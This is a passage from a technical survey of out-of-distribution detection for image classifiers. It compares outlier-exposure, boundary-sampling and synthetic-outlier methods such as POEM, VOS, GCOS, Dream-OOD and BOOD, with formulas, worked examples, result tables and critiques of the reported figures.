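| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 34.89 | 32.95 | 32.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 35.03 | 35.91 | 31.86 |

No method is best throughout, and the energy loss no longer has the clear lead it had in the earlier table. On CIFAR-10, replacing Tiny Images with OpenImages changes the results much more than replacing one loss with another. Energy fine-tuning on OpenImages also reduced accuracy more, from 77.16% to 73.47% on CIFAR-100.

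The near-OOD results are worse than the averages. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, an ordinary classifier's softmax score had an FPR95 of about 60%. Energy fine-tuning lowered this to 30.03% with outliers from Tiny Images but raised it to 65.60% with outliers from OpenImages. With the ID and OOD datasets swapped, fine-tuning made detection worse with both outlier sets, raising FPR95 from about 81% to 84.27% with Tiny Images and 92.76% with OpenImages. Fine-tuning can make a network excellent at rejecting house numbers and noise but more likely to accept images of unfamiliar animals and vehicles.

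Bitterwolf and colleagues also used SVHN house numbers as the only training outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The binary classifier then rejected every SVHN test image at the usual threshold, but it accepted 72.95% of the OOD images from other sources, more than a classifier trained without outliers accepted using its softmax score.

Even a large and varied collection of outliers can fail if researchers shrink them with a different resizing method from the ID images, because the network can learn to recognise the traces of resizing. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that such a network separated the training data perfectly but learned nothing useful about other OOD images.

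### POEM: sampling the boundary

Most images in a large collection are easy to tell from the ID data, and once the network handles them they add little to the loss. Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, therefore select boundary cases, the outliers that the current network finds hardest to separate from ID images. They keep the energy loss of Liu and colleagues and change only which outliers enter it. (Their paper lists margins of −7 for ID images and −25 for outliers, which again look exchanged.)

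POEM keeps a probability distribution over possible boundaries. For each round of selection, it draws one at random and picks the images nearest to it, rather than relying on the network's current boundary, which is badly wrong early in training. This is Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance using what is known against trying something new.

The boundary is linear in the network's features. If φ(x) is the feature vector of an image and w a vector of weights, then f(x) = w · φ(x) is positive on the outlier side and negative on the ID side. In each pass through the training data, POEM does the following:

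1. Draw a pool of 400,000 images at random from the auxiliary dataset, a version of ImageNet shrunk to small images.
2. Compute f(x) for every image in the pool, using the current draw of w.
3. Keep the 50,000 images with the smallest |f(x)|, which are the nearest to the boundary. This is also the number of ID training images.
4. Train the classifier on the ID images and these outliers, with cross-entropy and the energy margins.
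5. Store the new features, keeping those from the last four passes, and fit w to them by Bayesian linear regression. The target for f(x) is 3 on outliers and −3 on ID images, which correspond to outlier probabilities of 95% and 5%.
6. Draw a new w from the result and start again.

Bayesian regression produces a whole distribution for w, called the posterior, where ordinary regression gives a single best value. Suppose the columns of a matrix Φ hold the stored features, the vector y holds their targets, σ² is the assumed noise in the targets, and Σ is the covariance of w before any data. Then w has a normal distribution with

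covariance S = (ΦΦᵀ/σ² + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹ and mean SΦy/σ²

The spread is small in directions where the stored features vary a lot, and stays wide in directions where the data say little.

The random draw of w can change which image is selected. Suppose image A has features (0.1, 2) and image B has features (0.4, −2). If w is (3, 0), |f| is 0.3 for A and 1.2 for B, so A is closer to the boundary. If the next draw is (3, 0.5), |f| is 1.3 for A and 0.2 for B, so B is closer. When the second weight is uncertain, both images have a chance of being selected over several passes.

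Ming and colleagues compared POEM with training on randomly chosen outliers with the same energy loss, and with NTOM, an earlier method that also picks hard outliers. NTOM adds an "outlier" class to the classifier and selects outliers by the network's current confidence, without accounting for uncertainty about the boundary. The table gives the average FPR95 for a DenseNet, another convolutional network, over the same six test sets that Liu and colleagues used.

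| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-100, FPR95 (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy loss, random outliers | 4.62 | 19.25 | 5.0 |
| NTOM | 4.38 | 19.96 | 7.4 |
| POEM | 2.54 | 15.14 | 10.3 |

POEM's results are averages of five runs, with standard deviations of 0.56 and 1.16 points. On CIFAR-100, its classification accuracy was 73.41%, slightly higher than the 72.39% with random outliers but below the 74.05% of a classifier trained without outliers. With Tiny Images in place of ImageNet, POEM's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 1.56%, compared with 3.38% for random outliers.

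Two of the ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time, support the selection rule. Tripling the number of random outliers lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 only from 19.25% to 19.19%, so POEM's advantage probably doesn't come from the random version having too few outliers. Ming and colleagues also trained POEM with NTOM's extra-class loss. On CIFAR-100 this version reached an FPR95 of 17.11%, nearly three points lower than NTOM, and the energy loss accounts for the remaining two points of POEM's lead.

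The results for individual test sets are less uniform than the averages. For the published CIFAR-100 network, FPR95 is 0% on both iSUN and the shrunken LSUN scenes, but 49.85% on patches cut from LSUN at full size. Liu and colleagues found the reverse pattern when they used Tiny Images as the outliers, and the patches were the easiest of the six test sets. One possible explanation is that the network has learned to recognize traces of shrinking, since the outliers from ImageNet are also shrunken photographs. Overlap in content between ImageNet and the test sets could also affect the results.

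Ming and colleagues also support their method with a theorem, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments. The theorem assumes that the ID and outlier features form two round Gaussian clouds, centred at μ and −μ and far apart compared with their width. The classifier separates them using the difference between the average ID feature and the average outlier feature. The guaranteed error rate improves as the selected outliers get closer to the boundary. But the theorem does not include a comparison with random selection. The same steps give a lower bound on the separation that is more than twice as large for random outliers as for selected ones, because outliers from halfway between the clouds bring the two averages closer together.

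### Hopfield Boosting: weighting by a different energy

POEM either uses an outlier in a given pass or leaves it out. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) gives every outlier a weight and draws those near the boundary more often. The idea comes from boosting, a technique that trains a series of simple classifiers and gives more weight to examples that earlier ones classified poorly.

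Their weights come from the energy of a modern Hopfield network, a type of memory that stores a set of vectors and compares new vectors with them. This energy also contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, but the sum runs over stored images, while the sum in E(x) runs over classes. If the memory holds vectors x₁, …, x_N, the part that measures similarity to a new vector ξ is

lse(X, ξ) = (1/β) log( exp(β x₁·ξ) + … + exp(β x_N·ξ) )

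The constant β controls how strongly the closest stored vectors dominate. Hofmann and colleagues store ID vectors in a memory X and outlier vectors in a memory O, scale all vectors to length one, and define a boundary energy:

E_b(ξ) = lse(X, ξ) + lse(O, ξ) − 2 lse(X and O together, ξ)

Let A be the sum of exponentials over the ID vectors and B the sum over the outlier vectors, and write r for A/(A + B). Then β · E_b = log A + log B − 2 log(A + B), which simplifies to

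β · E_b = log( r (1 − r) )

The share r estimates the probability that ξ is ID. E_b is highest when r is one half and falls as r approaches 0 or 1. Unlike a high E(x), which indicates that an image is OOD, a high E_b indicates that it is near the boundary.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Pass the ID images and the outliers through the network and a small added module to get their vectors.
2. Compute E_b for every outlier and apply a softmax to β · E_b. This makes the weight of each outlier proportional to r(1 − r).
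3. Draw a batch of ID images with equal chances and a batch of outliers according to the weights.
4. Use the vectors of this batch as the two memories, and compute the average E_b of all the images in it.
5. Update the network to reduce cross-entropy plus a multiple of that average. Lowering E_b moves images away from regions where the two groups mix.

An outlier with r = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25 before scaling, and one with r = 0.01 has a weight of 0.0099. The boundary case therefore appears in training about 25 times as often, but the easy outlier can still appear.

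Hofmann and colleagues report that Hopfield Boosting reduced average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 0.92%, from 2.28% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-100, it fell to 7.94%, from 11.76% according to the abstract and 11.38% according to the list of contributions. On ImageNet-1k, it fell from 50.74% to 36.60%. Hopfield Boosting changes both the loss and the selection of outliers, so these results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the weights and how much from the new loss.

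### Hard outliers and varied outliers

POEM keeps one image in eight from its pool, so a kind of image near the boundary can become up to eight times as common among the training outliers. If such an image was equally likely to be ID or OOD before selection, the formula gives it an ideal energy of −14 with margins of −23 and −5. After an eightfold increase, its probability of being ID falls to 1/9 and its ideal energy rises to −7. The detector therefore becomes stricter near the boundary, including towards any ID images there.

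Selecting hard outliers removes the ones far from the boundary. If a region contains neither ID images nor selected outliers, the loss does not determine the energy there, so the energy depends on how the network extrapolates. A network trained only on hard outliers may therefore handle easy ones badly. POEM's changing draws and Hopfield Boosting's small but non-zero weights both reduce this risk, because the selected outliers cover more of the space over the course of training.

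Experiments give some support to using varied outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a good outlier collection is large, consists mainly of natural images and covers many kinds of content. Their poor results with house numbers (SVHN) fit that advice, but SVHN is both narrow in content and very different from CIFAR, so either could explain the result. Halving POEM's pool raised its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 2.54% to 4.23%, which removed most of its advantage over random outliers (4.62%). Ming and colleagues still describe POEM as insensitive to pool size, because AUROC fell only from 99.40% to 99.29%. A smaller pool contains fewer hard images as well as less variety, and either could have raised FPR95.

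NTOM's results on near-OOD images give the clearest warning about choosing hard outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested NTOM with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and Tiny Images as the outliers. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, softmax | 71.38 | 75.33 |
| Softmax outlier exposure | 94.06 | 79.53 |
| Energy margins | 96.54 | 77.39 |
| NTOM | 96.20 | 62.44 |

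NTOM matches the other methods on house numbers, but on CIFAR-10, the hardest test, it does far worse than a classifier trained without outliers. It uses a different network from the other three, which may account for part of the gap, but training on the hardest outliers in the pool did not make it good at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Such a problem would not have shown up on the six test sets used for POEM, which contain house numbers, textures and scenes but no near-OOD objects.

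Selection is also limited to images already in the pool. If the outliers for the bird-feeder classifier include no finches, those nearest the boundary might be leaves or toy birds, and a real greenfinch could still lie on the accepted side.

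## Virtual outliers made in a classifier's feature space

A virtual outlier is a made-up feature vector that researchers treat as the features of an unknown object. A classifier's last layer computes its logits from a feature vector, so researchers can train that layer on the virtual outlier directly, without an image. Making virtual outliers requires no outside data, and they can lie in parts of the feature space that no collection of real outliers covers.

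### VOS: the tail of a Gaussian

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach in *VOS*, short for Virtual Outlier Synthesis. During training, VOS repeats these steps:

1. Keep a buffer of recent feature vectors for each class.
2. Fit a Gaussian to each class by computing the mean μ_k and the covariance Σ.
3. Draw random vectors from each Gaussian and keep those with a density below a threshold ε.
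4. Compute the energies of the kept vectors and of the current ID features.
5. Update the network with cross-entropy plus a second loss that separates the two groups of energies.

For a vector z with m components, the density in step 3 is

p_k(z) = (2π)^(−m/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k))

The product (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k) is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations z is from the class mean μ_k.

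Suppose there is only one feature, and a class has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The density peaks at 0.199. With a density threshold of ε = 0.005, the tail begins 2.72 standard deviations from the mean, so VOS keeps values below 4.57 or above 15.43 as outliers. It rejects a draw of 12, which has a density of 0.121, and keeps a draw of 16, which has a density of 0.0022. Only about one draw in 150 lands in the tail.

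Energy plays no part in this placement. The Gaussian alone decides where the outliers go, and energy enters only in the loss. VOS computes E(z) from the logits of z in the usual way. A small learned function φ turns the energy into the probability that z is ID:

p(ID | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ(E(z))))

The second loss is the average of −log p(ID | z) over ID features plus the average of −log(1 − p(ID | z)) over virtual outliers. If φ(E) = −E − 8, an ID feature with an energy of −11 is assigned a 95% probability of being ID and has a loss of 0.05. An outlier with an energy of −7 has a loss of 0.31, and one with an energy of −10 has a loss of 2.13, so training concentrates on outliers with ID-like energies. The loss needs no fixed margins because training fits φ, which sets the boundary.

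VOS has done well in object detection, where a network finds the objects in a picture and classifies each one. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) lists results for a detector trained on the PASCAL-VOC dataset, with objects from MS-COCO as the outliers. FPR95 is 56.89% with the plain energy score and 47.53% with VOS, and accuracy on the known objects is unchanged. In image classification, VOS may not improve on the plain energy score. *Beyond Empirical Support* (Sun and Liu, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 49.02% for VOS on ImageNet-100, while Gao and colleagues measured 48.68% for plain energy on the same type of network.

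### What the last layer can separate

The linear last layer limits what the VOS loss can achieve. Because each logit is a linear function of z, E(z) is concave, so the energy halfway between two points is at least the average of their energies. Two outliers on opposite sides of a class mean therefore cannot both have a higher energy than the mean.

In a classifier with one feature z and two logits, z and −z, the centre of a class at z = 5 has an energy of −5.00. An outlier at z = 2, towards the other class, has an energy of −2.02, so a detector can reject it. An outlier at z = 8 has an energy of −8.00, which is more ID-like than the class centre's, so no threshold on E can reject this outlier and accept the centre.

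The same argument applies to VOS as a whole. In a Gaussian, a tail sample is an ordinary sample moved further from the mean along the same line. If a class's features are Gaussian, its virtual outliers cannot have a higher average energy than its ID features, whatever the weights of the last layer. Real features are not exactly Gaussian, and a detector depends more on rankings than on averages, so VOS can still help, especially between classes, but it cannot use E to enclose a class on all sides.

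A virtual outlier enters the network at the last layer, so its own loss term cannot train the earlier layers. Real outliers avoid this limit because they pass through the whole network, and the earlier layers can learn to move their features elsewhere.

### Replacing the Gaussian

A single Gaussian can also misrepresent a class. Male blackbirds are black and females are brown, so their features might form two clusters, at 4 and 16 on some axis. A Gaussian fitted to both has its highest density at 10, so VOS would never place an outlier there, even though there are no blackbirds at that point.

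Tao, Du and colleagues (2023) dropped the Gaussian model of each class in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS). NPOS finds ID features whose nearest neighbours are far away, adds random noise to them, and keeps the resulting samples that fall in sparse regions. These regions can include the inner edges of the two clumps. On CIFAR-100, Sun and Liu list an average FPR95 of 46.68% for NPOS and 73.98% for VOS. About half of that difference comes from house-number images, where FPR95 falls from 78.50% with VOS to 11.14% with NPOS. On the Places365 scenes, it falls only from 84.55% to 79.08%.

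VOS also checks each outlier against only one class. Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023) point out in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* that a vector in the tail of one class may be typical of another. In the one-feature example, the outlier at 16 would be a poor choice if a second class had a mean of 18 and the same standard deviation. Its density under that class would be 0.121, about 55 times its density under the first.

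Their solution is to model all classes together with a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that maps the features to a standard Gaussian. The density of a feature vector z is then

log p(z) = log p_G(f(z)) + log |det J(z)|

where p_G is the standard Gaussian density and J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The joint density is a weighted sum of the class densities, p(z) = Σ π_k p_k(z), so p_k(z) can be at most p(z)/π_k. Where the joint density is very low, the density of every reasonably common class must be low too.

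Kumar and colleagues tried two ways of choosing outliers. In the first, they drew samples from the flow and kept the least likely. Keeping one out of 200 worked better than keeping several, because the extra ones often lay among the ID features. Drawing many more samples eventually made detection worse, probably because the least likely one was then too far from those features.

The second way moves samples to the edge of the ID data by repeating

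z ← z − τ ∂log p(z)/∂z

where τ is the step size. The steps stop when the average log-density of the outliers falls to that of the least likely ID feature. Kumar and colleagues describe this as Langevin dynamics, which normally adds random noise at every step, but the printed formula has no noise term and amounts to ordinary gradient descent. Since the stopping rule uses an average, individual outliers can end up on either side of the edge. As in VOS, energy appears only in the loss, where a small classifier separates the energies of ID features and outliers.

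### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that earlier methods produce outliers that are too similar to one another. Their method, HamOS, generates a chain of outliers, each starting from the one before. An added module first maps the features to vectors of length one. For two neighbouring classes u and v, let d_u(z) and d_v(z) be the distances from z to its k-th nearest stored feature in each class. The method defines a potential energy

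U(z) = −log( (d_u(z) + d_v(z)) / 2 )

U is computed from distances instead of logits. Unlike E, it is low when z is far from both classes.

The chain starts at the midpoint between the two class centres. In each round, the method gives z a random push and simulates its motion as if it were a ball rolling over a surface of height U. It then applies the usual Monte Carlo acceptance test, which compares the sum of potential and kinetic energy before and after the move. A second test rejects any point whose estimated ID density is much higher than at the start, since z could otherwise move into another class.

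In the long run, such a chain visits points in proportion to their average distance from the two classes, so a point twice as far away is only twice as likely. This is a weak preference, and much of the variety probably comes from the random pushes and the many starting points. Li and Zhang keep the positions from all rounds, so the chain does not have to settle, and they get a mix of easy and hard outliers. They report FPR95 improvements of 27.17% on CIFAR-10 and 5.96% on CIFAR-100 over competing methods. The trained network can use a distance-based score for detection, which avoids the limit on E described above.

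### Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis

Karzanov and Detyniecki also give up Gaussian sampling. Their method, GCOS, moves away from each class in directions along which its features hardly vary:

1. Before each pass through the training data, compute the squared Mahalanobis distances of some held-out ID images from their class means. Record the 95th and 99th percentiles for each class.
2. Find the principal components of each class, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the features vary along them. Set aside the leading ones that account for 90% of the variance.
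3. Pick a direction v from the rest, or average several of them.
4. Search for the two step lengths at which μ + αv reaches the 95th and 99th percentiles.
5. Draw α at random between these two lengths, choose a random sign, and use μ ± αv as the outlier.

A GCOS outlier is very different from a Gaussian tail sample. The main experiments use 128 features. If these were exactly Gaussian, the two percentiles of squared distance would be about 155 and 168, compared with an average of 128. A VOS tail sample at that distance is only 10–15% further from the class mean than usual in a typical direction, whereas a GCOS outlier is at the class mean in every direction but one, and 12.5 to 13 standard deviations away in that one.

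GCOS uses Mahalanobis distance to place outliers and energy to train on them. Karzanov and Detyniecki argue that energy is unsuitable for placing them, because early in training it may not rise steadily with distance, and the search for the right step length relies on a score that does. The loss for an ID feature and an outlier is

max(0, S(z_ID) − S(z_OOD) + m)

where m adapts to the spread of the ID scores in each batch. The paper defines S as log Σ w_i exp(f_i(z)), with a weight w_i for each class. Apart from the weights, this is −E. Minimising the loss as printed would raise E on ID features and lower it on outliers, the reverse of what the detector needs, so the formula probably lacks a minus sign.

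The table shows FPR95 in per cent on the four main datasets.

| Dataset | OOD images | No outliers | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digits in unfamiliar colours | 32.50 | 18.50 | 1.00 | 23.50 |
| Stanford Dogs | Similar breeds | 80.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 24.00 |
| MVTec | Defective objects | 27.69 | 70.77 | 23.08 | 3.08 |
| Retinopathy | Other eye diseases | 81.50 | 80.00 | 73.00 | 80.00 |

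GCOS beats VOS on every dataset in the main results. In the five-run means, reported in an appendix, it beats VOS only on MVTec, equals it on the eye images, and does worse on the digits and dogs. Its AUROC on MVTec in the main results, 95.61%, is more than ten standard deviations below the five-run mean of 98.71%, so the two sets of runs probably differ in more than the random seed. The recoloured digits and defective objects belong to known classes, so they are not OOD by the label-based definition.

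In the CIFAR experiments, Karzanov and Detyniecki changed the outliers and the loss separately, which makes the two effects easier to tell apart. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, both averaged over four OOD sets and for the other CIFAR dataset alone, which is near-OOD.

| Outliers and loss | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
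| Gaussian outliers, VOS loss | 36.00 | 49.00 | 67.50 | 80.00 |
| GCOS outliers, VOS loss | 41.63 | 56.50 | 67.25 | 83.50 |
| GCOS outliers, GCOS loss | 43.25 | 72.50 | 72.50 | 89.50 |

The full method does worst on near-OOD images, which are its intended target. The concavity of E may be one reason. Karzanov and Detyniecki observe that GCOS outliers tend to lie on the outer sides of two neighbouring classes. Because E is concave, any point on the line segment between two outliers has at least as high an energy as the lower-energy outlier.

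On ImageNet-100 the two methods are nearly equal, with an average FPR95 of 27.6% for GCOS and 28.4% for VOS. Both figures are far better than the 49.02% that Sun and Liu list for VOS, probably because both methods started from a network already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

In GCOS, the number of outliers per class had no clear effect. Averaging more directions helped, while raising the variance threshold from 90% towards 100% hurt because it leaves few directions to choose from.

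### The Sinkhorn method

Sun and Liu use an energy to place the outliers, but it is not computed from logits. It measures how well the stored ID features z₁, …, z_n support a point z:

E_S(z) = −ε log( (1/n) Σ exp(−d(z, z_i)/ε) )

Here d is a distance and ε is a smoothing constant, unrelated to the density threshold in VOS. A high E_S means z is OOD-like, as with E. The name comes from Sinkhorn optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible. To compute E_S(z), weights are assigned to the stored features so as to minimize their weighted average distance from z plus a penalty for relying on only a few of them. E_S(z) is that minimum. For three stored features at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, with ε = 0.05, E_S is 0.149. The nearest feature gets 88% of the weight and the furthest almost none.

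The sampler works as follows:

1. Compute E_S for the ID features and take those with the highest values as anchors.
2. Pick an anchor and add random noise to it many times, 256 in the image experiments.
3. Accept the candidates whose E_S is above a threshold, by default around the 95th percentile of the ID energies. For images, they must also stay close to a text vector for the anchor's class.
4. Keep the accepted candidate with the highest E_S.

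Sun and Liu directly tested where the outliers fall, using simulated time series with a known boundary. Their method placed 62.9% of its outliers in a narrow band just outside the boundary, compared with 30.5% for a kernel density estimate, 29.8% for nearest neighbours and 22.9% for random outliers. However, coverage was uneven, at only 1.2% in the worst-covered region.

They also replaced the outliers in CARLA, an existing anomaly detector for time series, leaving the rest unchanged. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.432 over five datasets with the Sinkhorn outliers, compared with 0.393 with a kernel density estimate, 0.390 with nearest neighbours and 0.362 with CARLA's own outliers. Moving the acceptance threshold from the 95th percentile to the 50th lowered F1 to 0.387, and moving it to the 99th lowered F1 to 0.384.

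The choice of anchors mattered most in the ablations. With the full method, the nearest ID feature to an outlier came from the anchor's class 99.9% of the time. This fell to 32.9% without high-energy anchors, about the same as for random outliers. Removing the acceptance threshold lowered it only to 98.8%.

The advantage over kernel density estimates is harder to attribute to optimal transport. A kernel density estimate places a small Gaussian bump on each stored feature and adds up the bumps. Sun and Liu acknowledge that E_S ranks points the same way when d is the squared Euclidean distance, but they treat this as a special case. Their experiments use vectors of length one and cosine distance, which for such vectors is half the squared Euclidean distance. With the same stored features and a matching bump width, the two methods should therefore choose the same points, so the measured gap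 probably comes from other settings.

For image data, Sun and Liu use Stable Diffusion to turn the accepted vectors into pictures, then train on the pictures. This gives an average FPR95 of 12.44% on CIFAR-100, but it is little evidence of how well training on the feature vectors alone would work.

Both methods from 2026 start the outlier region at about the 95th percentile of the ID data, so roughly one ID feature in twenty lies in that region. Training on outliers from that region may teach the network to reject rare ID images, such as a blackbird with white patches.

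### Vectors that no image could produce

A made-up feature vector may not correspond to any possible input. A ResNet or WideResNet computes its final features by setting negative values to zero and then averaging, so no image can produce a negative feature. If a feature has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 within a class, a Gaussian gives it a negative value in 16% of samples. If many of the 128 features are like this, nearly every sample contains an impossible value. Sun and Liu raise the related problem that a point in a sparse region may simply be far from anything a generator can turn into a meaningful picture.

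Impossible vectors may still be useful for training. The same weights produce the logits everywhere in feature space, so training on an impossible vector also changes the energies of real images. Only detection results can establish whether that change helps.

The main argument for feature vectors, which Li and Zhang stress, is that sampling them avoids the heavy computation of image generators. Karzanov and Detyniecki found that generating GCOS outliers took 36 milliseconds per training batch with 10 classes and 380 milliseconds with 100. The time grows in proportion to the number of classes and reaches 3.8 seconds with 1,000, so the method is fast only when there are few classes.

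Feature vectors also allow direct control of distance. GCOS can place an outlier exactly at the 97th percentile of a class, which would be hard to request from an image generator. But this distance is measured in feature space, so it reflects the content of an image only as well as the network does. If the network gives a greenfinch nearly the same features as a chaffinch, any vector representing the greenfinch lies among the ID features, where every method in this section would avoid placing an outlier. Separating the two birds requires changing the earlier layers, which requires training on an actual image.

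## Dream-OOD and BOOD: turning boundary features into images

Dream-OOD, which Du and colleagues introduced in *Dream the Impossible*, trains on images instead of feature vectors. It picks a vector outside the known classes and uses Stable Diffusion to turn it into an image. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps this process but picks the vector differently.

### From feature vectors to pictures

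Stable Diffusion's text encoder converts each word of a prompt into a vector, its token embedding. In the prompt "A high-quality photo of a jellyfish", both methods replace the vector for "jellyfish" with one of their own. They leave the sampling steps alone, whereas GOOD, covered in the next section, steers them directly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an image encoder so that the feature vector of each training image points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of its class name.
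2. Use these features to find new vectors outside the ID region.
3. Put each new vector into the prompt in place of the class name and generate an image.
4. Train a classifier on the ID images and the generated images, with cross-entropy and an energy-based loss.

Without step 1, Stable Diffusion could make no sense of the new vectors, because an ordinary classifier's features have no relation to words. The loss for that step is

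−log( exp(a_y · z/t) / Σⱼ exp(a_j · z/t) )

where z is the image's feature vector scaled to length one, a_j is the embedding of class j's name, y is the correct class and t is a temperature. This is ordinary cross-entropy with a_j · z/t as the logits. The text encoder stays fixed, so training can only move the image features towards the right name.

In step 4, a small network φ turns each image's energy into a probability of being ID, as in VOS. Dream-OOD also uses φ's output as its final score. Since φ has three layers, its output need not always rise or always fall with energy, so the detector can reject images with unusually low or high energies.

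Both teams trained a ResNet-34 and used Stable Diffusion v1.4 to generate 1,000 images per class, or 100,000 for each of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100.

### Dream-OOD: sampling sparse regions

Dream-OOD takes its sampling rule from NPOS, which adds Gaussian noise to ID features whose k-th nearest neighbour is far away. Dream-OOD makes many noisy copies of each such feature and keeps the one whose k-th nearest neighbour is furthest away.

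Du and colleagues got the best detection with a reported noise variance of 0.03. Token embeddings in Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 768 components, so this noise would have a typical length of 4.8, almost five times the length of the feature, and the resulting image would have little in common with the original. If 0.03 is really the standard deviation, the typical length is 0.83. That fits better with the pictures, which gradually drift away from jellyfish and ladybirds as the noise increases. With the variance at 0.2, the images were far-OOD and did not help. Changing k between 100 and 500 made little difference.

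Du and colleagues also tried four simpler ways of producing the vector:

| Source of the vector | ImageNet-100, AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class name plus random noise | 89.91 | 45.33 |
| Class name plus learned noise | 91.45 | 48.05 |
| Halfway between two class names | 90.82 | 43.36 |
| Names of other classes | 87.84 | 49.89 |
| Dream-OOD | 92.02 | 40.31 |

The other class names came from the 900 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-100, so those pictures should be genuine outliers. Yet training on them gave a lower AUROC on ImageNet-100 than the energy score without outlier training (89.46%).

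### BOOD: crossing a class boundary

BOOD pushes features across the boundary between two known classes. It uses the encoder from step 1 as a classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose name embedding is most similar to its features. It then repeats the update

z ← z + α · sign(∇_z loss)

where the loss is the cross-entropy for the correct class. The gradient points in the direction that makes the correct class less likely. Because BOOD uses only the sign, each update moves every component of z up or down by the same amount, α = 0.015. The vectors come from these steps:

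1. Count the updates that each training feature needs before its predicted class changes, up to a maximum of 100.
2. Keep the 5% of features that need the fewest.
3. Update each of these until its predicted class changes, then twice more.

Suppose the features have only two dimensions, with "blackbird" at (1, 0) and "robin" at (0, 1). Three updates move the features of a blackbird picture from (0.74, 0.67) to (0.725, 0.685), (0.71, 0.70) and then (0.695, 0.715), where the prediction changes to robin. Two more updates give (0.665, 0.745), and Stable Diffusion generates an image from that vector.

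In 768 dimensions, a single update has a length of 0.42, while the original feature has a length of 1. The number of updates is therefore only a coarse measure of how close a feature is to the boundary.

### Results and cost

The table gives FPR95 as a percentage. The two papers list identical figures for the other methods, so Liao and colleagues probably reused the published values.

| ID data | OOD test set | Energy, no outliers | NPOS | Dream-OOD | BOOD |
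|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 84.90 | 11.14 | 58.75 | 5.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 82.05 | 79.08 | 70.85 | 40.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 81.75 | 56.27 | 24.25 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | 73.55 | 51.72 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 78.70 | 35.20 | 46.60 | 5.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average | 80.19 | 46.68 | 40.31 | 10.67 |
| ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist | 32.50 | 53.84 | 24.10 | 18.33 |
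| ImageNet-100 | Places | 50.80 | 59.66 | 39.87 | 33.33 |
| ImageNet-100 | SUN | 47.60 | 53.54 | 36.88 | 37.92 |
| ImageNet-100 | Textures | 63.80 | 8.98 | 53.99 | 51.88 |
| ImageNet-100 | Average | 48.68 | 44.00 | 38.76 | 35.37 |

BOOD improves on Dream-OOD by almost 30 points on CIFAR-100 but by only 3.4 points on ImageNet-100. Its classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 78.03%, one point below that of the classifier trained without outliers. On ImageNet-100 its accuracy is 87.92%, slightly above that classifier's. Dream-OOD also has only a small lead on ImageNet-100 over ReAct, the best method that needs no outliers. ReAct limits unusually large feature values in a trained network and has an average FPR95 of 41.17%.

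Du and colleagues compared Dream-OOD with outlier exposure trained on 300,000 real images, using CIFAR-100 as the ID data. Dream-OOD had the better FPR95, 40.31% against 54.32%, but the worse AUROC, 90.15% against 91.34%.

On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD took about 8.2 hours to train the encoder, 10.1 hours to generate the images and 8.5 hours to train the classifier. VOS took 8.2 hours in total. Liao and colleagues timed Dream-OOD and BOOD at about 16.7 hours each. Finding the vectors took at most 0.1 hours of that, so the choice between the two methods hardly affects the total time.

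### Is a class boundary also the edge of the ID data?

Liao and colleagues argue that images near a decision boundary give a detector the most useful information, and they cite POEM as evidence. But the boundary in POEM is between ID images and outliers, not between known classes as in BOOD. Liao and colleagues also object that Dream-OOD's sparse regions have no explicit relation to class boundaries, which is a weakness only if outliers should be at those boundaries.

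A photograph can lie on a class boundary and still be ID. For example, a blurred photograph of a bird that could be a blackbird or a song thrush still shows one of the twelve species. A photograph of a greenfinch is OOD, but its features could fall well inside the region for one of the twelve.

Whether the energy score suggests that a crossing is ID depends on the temperature t and on how similar the class names are. Suppose an encoder has two classes, both name embeddings have length one, and t is 0.1, as in Dream-OOD. If the embeddings are at right angles, a feature that matches one name exactly has an energy of −10.0, and a feature halfway between the names has a more OOD-like energy of −7.8. If the embeddings have a cosine of 0.8, the energies are −10.1 and −10.2, so the halfway feature is slightly more ID-like. At BOOD's temperature of 1, the halfway feature has the lower energy in both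 cases. BOOD also favours features that need few updates, which are more likely to lie between similar classes.

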